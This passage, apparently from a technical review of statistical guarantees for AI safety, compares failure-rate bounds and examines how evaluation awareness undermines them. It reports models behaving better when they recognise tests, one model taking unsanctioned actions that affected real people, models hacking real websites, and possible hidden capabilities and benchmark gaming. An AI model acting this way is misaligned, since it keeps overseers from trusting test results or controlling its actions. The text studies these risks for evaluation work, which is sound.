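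For example, suppose k is 5, T is 1 and an off-topic answer has ten tokens. If S gives each token a probability of one in 1,000, the bound is 32¹⁰ × 10⁻³⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵. For an on-topic answer whose tokens each have a probability of one in 20, the bound is above 1, so it doesn't restrict the answer.

Retries help an attacker less here because the bound applies to every prompt. If the bound on an answer's probability is 10⁻¹⁰, an attacker who makes a million attempts has at most a one in 10,000 chance of getting that answer.

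### Tightness and refusals

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions. They set k so that the system rejected 10% of on-topic answers. In all three settings, 95% of the off-topic answers in their test data had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰.

In the medical setting, L had 8 billion parameters and S had 184 million. For the median off-topic answer, the bound was about 24 orders of magnitude below the probability L assigned to that answer given an ordinary prompt. S alone would also resist off-topic requests, but it was much worse at answering medical questions.

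Under a strict certificate, the filter rejects many useful answers. Capping the probability of each off-topic answer in the medical test set at 10⁻⁵ meant rejecting about 15% of on-topic answers. Emde and colleagues also measured performance on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, counting a question as correct only if L chose the right option and the filter accepted the reference answer.

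| Limit on each off-topic answer in the test set | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

The filter rejected far fewer on-topic answers when it only had to tell them apart from off-topic ones. At the best setting for this, it rejected 99% of off-topic answers and only 1% of on-topic ones. Most of the loss of on-topic answers comes from also requiring a proof that covers the worst answer in the test set.

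### Many answers and on-topic harm

VALID limits the probability of each off-topic answer separately, but there are very many such answers. Emde and colleagues give the example of a service that receives 10 requests a second and whose operator can tolerate one answer a year from a set of off-topic answers. They recommend a limit of about 10⁻⁹. The service receives 315 million requests a year, so any single answer in the set would appear at most 0.3 times a year on average. But if the set contained 10,000 answers, each just within the limit, together they could appear about 3,000 times a year.

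Adding the bounds for all off-topic answers of the same length gives

T × 2^(kN) × (probability that S produces an off-topic answer of length N).

An evaluator could estimate the last factor by sampling from S, and no attacker could influence the result, because S never sees a prompt. But the multiplier is far too large for this to help. With k at 5 and one attempt, it is about 10¹⁵ for ten-token answers. To bring the total bound below 100%, the evaluator would have to sample more than 3 × 10¹⁵ answers without getting an off-topic one of that length. Emde and colleagues consider the total intractable, so they report the bound for the worst answer in a finite test set. Harmful answers outside that set also have bounds, but nobody has checked how low they are.

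VALID also offers little protection against harmful answers on the permitted topic. A medical chatbot's answer that recommends ten times the safe dose uses the same vocabulary as one that recommends the right dose, and S may give both similar probabilities. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that S often cannot distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings.

Another gap is that S receives only the answer, not the question. In their example, a tax chatbot could correctly reply "Once a year" when asked how often to file a return, and give the same reply when asked how often to shower. They suggest training L to repeat the subject of the question in its answer.

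A general assistant is not limited to a narrow topic. If S were trained on everything the assistant may discuss, including chemistry and computer security, S would assign a much higher probability to many dangerous answers, and the bounds on those answers would be correspondingly weaker.

### Systems that recognize a test

A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test also creates a gap between testing and deployment. Sampling tasks independently from a realistic list does not help if the model can tell from the test environment that it is being tested. This undermines every bound computed from test results, but not VALID's, whose proof makes no assumptions about L's behavior.

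Suppose a model never fails when it believes it is in a test, and otherwise fails at a constant rate. If it recognizes a share r of test cases and mistakes a share d of real uses for tests, its real failure rate is

(1 − d) / (1 − r)

times the tested rate. In the labeling experiment by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 had an r of at least 98.9% for traditional evaluations and a d of 5.38%. A model that acted on such labels would fail at least 86 times as often in deployment as in testing. If it recognized every test, it would never fail one, and the result would provide no bound on its behavior in deployment.

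GPT-5.2 produced these labels on request, which does not show that it behaves differently in tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that measured behavior directly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs in an environment built to tempt it into cheating. The rate fell to 7% after peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line lowered the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%.

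peralice describes the work as very tentative, and it covers a single environment. The 34% may also be too low as an estimate of behavior outside tests, since the model could have recognized some of the runs without the added line.

In most evaluations, nobody knows how much a good result depended on the model recognizing that it was being tested. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran cybersecurity tests with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. Later analyses found much less of this behavior in newer models. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggested better alignment training as a possible reason, but AISI could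 not rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognized the evaluation.

Anthropic does measure how often its models recognize that they are being tested. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that a judge found this awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior.

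Discarding the 43% of transcripts would raise the upper bound after a clean result by a factor of about 1.75, but the new bound would probably still be too optimistic because it assumes that the other 57% are representative of real use. A scenario in which a model could do serious harm may look especially artificial, so the discarded transcripts could be the ones that mattered most. The judge may also have missed some cases of recognition.

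Training can make test results misleading even if the model never recognizes that it is being tested. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that it is hard to tell whether developers have simply taught their models to game alignment benchmarks.

### How METR weighed the evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, but argues that this awareness only partly undermines its alignment assessments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts this and argues that the assessments lose much more of their value if the model is dangerously misaligned.

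A calculation supports Mowshowitz's point. Suppose a dangerous model fails a tenth of the tests it does not recognize. If it recognized none, it would almost certainly fail at least one of 200 tests. If it recognized 99% of them and behaved well on those, it would have an 82% chance of passing all 200. A safe model would pass all 200 too, so a clean result would hardly help an evaluator tell the two apart.

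Records of real use avoid this problem as long as monitoring catches the failures and the model does not behave better because it expects to be monitored. Mowshowitz is skeptical of Anthropic's monitoring because the company overlooked an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, including three incidents in which a model hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a large retrospective review, after similar events at OpenAI.

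Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this conclusion for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training.

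Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

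Limited capabilities are more reassuring than good behavior in tests, because a model that cannot carry out a catastrophic plan is safe whether or not it recognizes the test. But evaluators measure capabilities with tests too, and a model could hide what it can do. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Mowshowitz thinks this is probably true for now, but objects that the evidence comes from evaluations, which a model with such capabilities might recognize. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if its claim about covert capabilities were false.

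## The same test results under each bound

Suppose an evaluator runs an AI system through 10,000 independent trials and sees no failures. The methods then give different 95% upper bounds on the failure rate, the highest about 41 times the lowest. The table also gives the number of trials without a failure each method needs to support two stricter claims.

| Method | 95% upper bound after 10,000 clean trials | Clean trials needed for 1 in 10,000 | Clean trials needed for 1 in a million |
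|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3 million |
| Betting, full stake | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3 million |
| Betting, stakes up to 0.5 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 60,000 | 6 million |
| Empirical Bernstein | 8.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 86,000 | 8.6 million |
| Cantelli | 1.9 × 10⁻³ | 190,000 | 19 million |
| Chebyshev | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 200,000 | 20 million |
| Hoeffding | 1.2 × 10⁻² | 150 million | 1.5 trillion |

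A valid rule that always reports the same number after a clean result cannot report a number below the exact bound. A system with a failure rate of 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ passes all 10,000 trials 5.5% of the time, so a rule that reported a lower rate after a clean result would be wrong about this system in more than 5% of tests.

The exact bound works the same way for any yes-or-no failure. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies it to software that detects AI-written text, where a failure is a false alarm on human writing. Showing that false alarms occur less than once in 1,000 documents requires testing 2,995 human-written documents and getting no false alarms. Those documents must not have been used to fit the detector.

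After a single failure, the full-stake betting bound would rise to 100%. Always staking 0.5 would instead give a bound of 7.4 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 4.7 × 10⁻⁴ for the exact method.

Conformal risk control gives 1/10,001, or about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴. This figure doesn't belong in the table because its guarantee is only marginal. As an upper confidence bound, it would have 63% confidence.

### Why Hoeffding's bound loses to Chebyshev's

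After n clean trials, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of about √(1.5/n), and Chebyshev's gives 20/(n + 20). The two bounds are equal at about 225 trials, where both are 8.2%. With more trials, Chebyshev's bound is lower, although Hoeffding's inequality is usually considered stronger. At 10,000 trials, Chebyshev's bound is about a sixth of Hoeffding's.

The difference comes from the variance. At a failure rate of 0.2%, the Chebyshev calculation uses the true variance of about 0.002, while Hoeffding's inequality allows for a variance as high as 1/4. If the Chebyshev calculation also used 1/4, its bound would be 2.2%, worse than Hoeffding's 1.2%.

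The ranking also depends on the confidence level. Above about 99.4% confidence, Hoeffding's bound is again lower than Chebyshev's and Cantelli's. An evaluator who accepts only a one-in-a-million chance of error would get a bound of 2.6% from Hoeffding and 99% from Chebyshev or Cantelli. The exact bound would be 0.14%.

The empirical Bernstein bound also tightens when the variance is small, but most of it is an allowance for variance that the test didn't reveal. Maurer and Pontil add √(2 ln(2/δ)/(n − 1)) to the sample standard deviation, where δ is the accepted chance of error. After 10,000 clean trials, this addition is 0.027 and produces six-sevenths of the bound.

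These differences matter most when data are scarce. When Kotte used only a tenth of each dataset to set the threshold for answering, the betting bound certified 4.2% of configurations, empirical Bernstein 1.9% and Hoeffding 1.1%.

### Three changes to the world behind the data

The same clean result can also arise in three other cases. In the first, the system has a hidden type of failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses. In the second, its losses are heavy-tailed and have no maximum. In the third, attackers find the hidden failure and make the inputs that trigger it 100 times as common. A bound marked "False" in the table is below the real value.

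| Method | Hidden failure | Size of heavy-tailed losses | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | True, 30 times the real rate | Useless, since it only counts failures | False |
| Betting, stakes up to 0.5 | True, 60 times the real rate | Useless without a known maximum | False |
| Empirical Bernstein | True, 86 times the real rate | Useless without a known maximum | False |
| Cantelli and Chebyshev | True, about 200 times the real rate | Useless if the variance is infinite | True by luck |
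| Hoeffding | True, about 1,200 times the real rate | Useless without a known maximum | True by luck |
| Conformal risk control | True on average over tests | Useless without a known maximum | False |
| Plug-in Cantelli | False, since it reports zero | False for very large losses | False |
| Straight-line tail forecast | False if the test misses the failure | False | False |
| Importance sampling, uncapped weights | False if the sample misses the failure | False if the sample misses the largest losses | False for the new traffic |

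### A hidden failure

Kaur calculates that a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses has a 90.5% chance of not appearing in 10,000 trials. The valid bounds allow for this. For a service with a million uses a day, the exact bound permits up to 300 failures a day, while the real number is about ten. The bound is correct but too loose to help an operator who can tolerate only one failure a day.

Plug-in Cantelli gives a failure rate of zero because, unlike empirical Bernstein, it does not account for unseen variance. The straight-line forecast can also be far too low if the test misses the hidden failure, as Schwarzer and Niekum warn.

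Angell and colleagues keep their importance-sampling estimates unbiased by mixing in the original model's word probabilities or by switching to the original model partway through the answer. The estimate is still too low when the sample misses the hidden failure. A valid bound requires capped weights, and it can be no lower than the exact bound from an ordinary test that finds no failures.

### Heavy-tailed losses

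Suppose the evaluator also records a dollar loss for each use, and the probability of a loss above x dollars is x^(−1.5) for any x of at least 1. The average loss is $3, and the variance is infinite. If a failure means a loss above $1,000, the failure rate is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and the test has a 73% chance of finding no failures. The exact bound of 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ still holds because it is based on a count of failures and doesn't depend on the shape of the tail.

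A bound on the average loss needs a maximum possible loss, and this distribution has none. The evaluator could count every loss above $1,000 as $1,000 and bound the average of these capped losses. With a sample average of $3 and a standard deviation of $10, Hoeffding's bound on the capped average would be about $15 and empirical Bernstein's about $4. Neither bound covers the part of any loss above $1,000. That part adds only 6 cents per use here, but the evaluator could not establish this from the test.

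Plug-in Cantelli fails in a less obvious way. With the same sample figures, it bounds the probability of a loss above $1,000 at 10⁻⁴, which is above the real 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. At $10,000, the bound and the real probability are both about one in a million. At $1 million, the bound is a tenth of the real probability. The bound falls with the square of the loss, while the real probability falls more slowly, so the bound increasingly understates the probability of very large losses, where the evaluator has no data.

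A straight-line forecast of these losses would also be too low. In a typical test, the ten largest losses would run from about $100 to $464. The line through them predicts that one use in a million costs more than about $1,200, but the real figure is $10,000. Schwarzer and Niekum note that the straight-line assumption fails for power-law tails like this one, as well as for bell curves, lognormal distributions and tails with a maximum.

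Estimating the shape of the tail from the 100 largest losses would avoid that error, but then the loss exceeded once in a million uses could plausibly be anywhere from about $1,000 to more than $100,000. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* illustrates how hard extrapolation is in practice with AI weather models, which do worse than physical models on record-breaking weather.

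An experiment with simulated robots shows how much the assumed shape of the tail can matter, even at moderate failure rates. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) trained one robot to run on a limited battery and another to reach a target while avoiding hazards. They then compared how often each robot exceeded its cost limit with the rate a bell curve would predict.

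| | Battery task | Hazard task |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from average cost to limit | 6.1 standard deviations | 5.0 standard deviations |
| Bell-curve prediction | about 10⁻⁹ | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Observed rate | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Cantelli's bound at that distance | 2.6% | 3.8% |

The bell curve's estimates were off by four to six orders of magnitude, while Cantelli's bound was above the observed rate in both tasks. This was a plug-in bound, computed from estimated means and variances. It probably held because failures were common enough to appear in the data, which would not be true of a failure that occurs once in a million episodes.

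### Attackers who find the failure

If attackers make the triggering inputs 100 times as common, the hidden failure's rate rises from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³. Every valid bound still holds for the distribution the evaluator tested, but the exact, betting and empirical Bernstein bounds are now false as claims about deployment. The Cantelli, Chebyshev and Hoeffding bounds are still above 10⁻³, but only because they were so loose. If the hidden failure had been two and a half times as common, the test would still have had a 78% chance of missing it, and only Hoeffding's bound would have been above the failure's rate after the attack.

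If an evaluator knew that no input could become more than 100 times as common as it was in testing, they could multiply each bound by 100. The exact bound would become 3.0%, the empirical Bernstein bound 8.6% and the Chebyshev bound 20%, while Hoeffding's would exceed 100%. These bounds would still be valid, but they would be too high to support a claim that failures are rare.

The factor is hard to determine. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. But those queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic that could answer that question.

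Much smaller shifts can break a guarantee. When Kotte made high-risk examples up to three times as common, the violation rate of a fixed threshold rose from 8% to 56%. A method that adjusted the threshold after each answer kept violations below 12%. That method learns from errors as they occur, which works when errors are common. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, the first error would take 100,000 uses on average to appear.

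The conformal guarantee also fails, because the probability that the system passes all 10,000 trials and then fails on its next use is now 0.09%, nine times the limit. Davidov and colleagues, who predict how many answers a user can draw before an unsafe one, warn that even harmless changes in what users ask can undermine their guarantee. Their guarantee still holds against an attacker who reacts to each refusal if the calibration data include the same kind of attacker, because their method allows answers to the same prompt to depend on each other in any way.

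Jones and colleagues studied larger deployments but not ones with a different mix of queries, and they note that real adversaries may adapt their queries. Suppose a straight-line forecast gives the worst of 100,000 queries an 8.3% chance of producing a harmful answer. If the riskiest queries became 100 times as common, the same line would give the worst of 100,000 a 41% chance.

Importance sampling is more reliable for a narrower claim, because an estimate for one fixed query doesn't change when attackers send that query more often. Angell and colleagues also combine their estimates with extreme-value theory to predict the risk from unseen queries, but those predictions depend on which queries arrive.

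### What the studies share and where they differ

In the studies of valid bounds, the errors were mostly on the safe side. Kotte's five random splits produced one violation among Hoeffding's 261 certificates, one among empirical Bernstein's 361 and one among betting's 409. Tangri and Calliess's training method, which uses Cantelli's inequality but does not provide a certificate, kept violations within the 2% limit in 82 of 90 training runs.

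That caution lowered the reward. On a task where a program crosses a frozen lake, the Cantelli method earned an average reward of 0.67 and met the limit in 87% of runs. A competing method that controls the average cost of the worst episodes earned 0.93 but met the limit in only 53% of runs.

The studies also tested their guarantees mainly where failures were common enough to be counted. Kotte's targets ranged from 5% to 40%, Tangri and Calliess allowed violations in 2% of episodes, and Davidov and colleagues allowed a 10% miss rate. Jones and colleagues forecast much rarer behavior, but without a confidence level.

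The methods differ most in how much information they get from each trial. Tangri and Calliess show that, when an evaluator counts violations, the squared relative error of the estimate is roughly 1/(pN), where p is the violation rate and N is the number of trials. When the evaluator uses the mean and variance of costs, it is roughly 1/(fN), where f is the share of trials with any cost. With 10,000 trials, a violation rate of 10⁻⁵ and costs in half the trials, the typical error is about three times the quantity being estimated for the first method, and between 1% and 2% of it for the second.

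The second figure measures how precisely the evaluator knows the Cantelli constraint, not the failure rate itself. The result also assumes that the most extreme losses are not too large compared with typical ones, an assumption that the heavy-tailed losses above violate.
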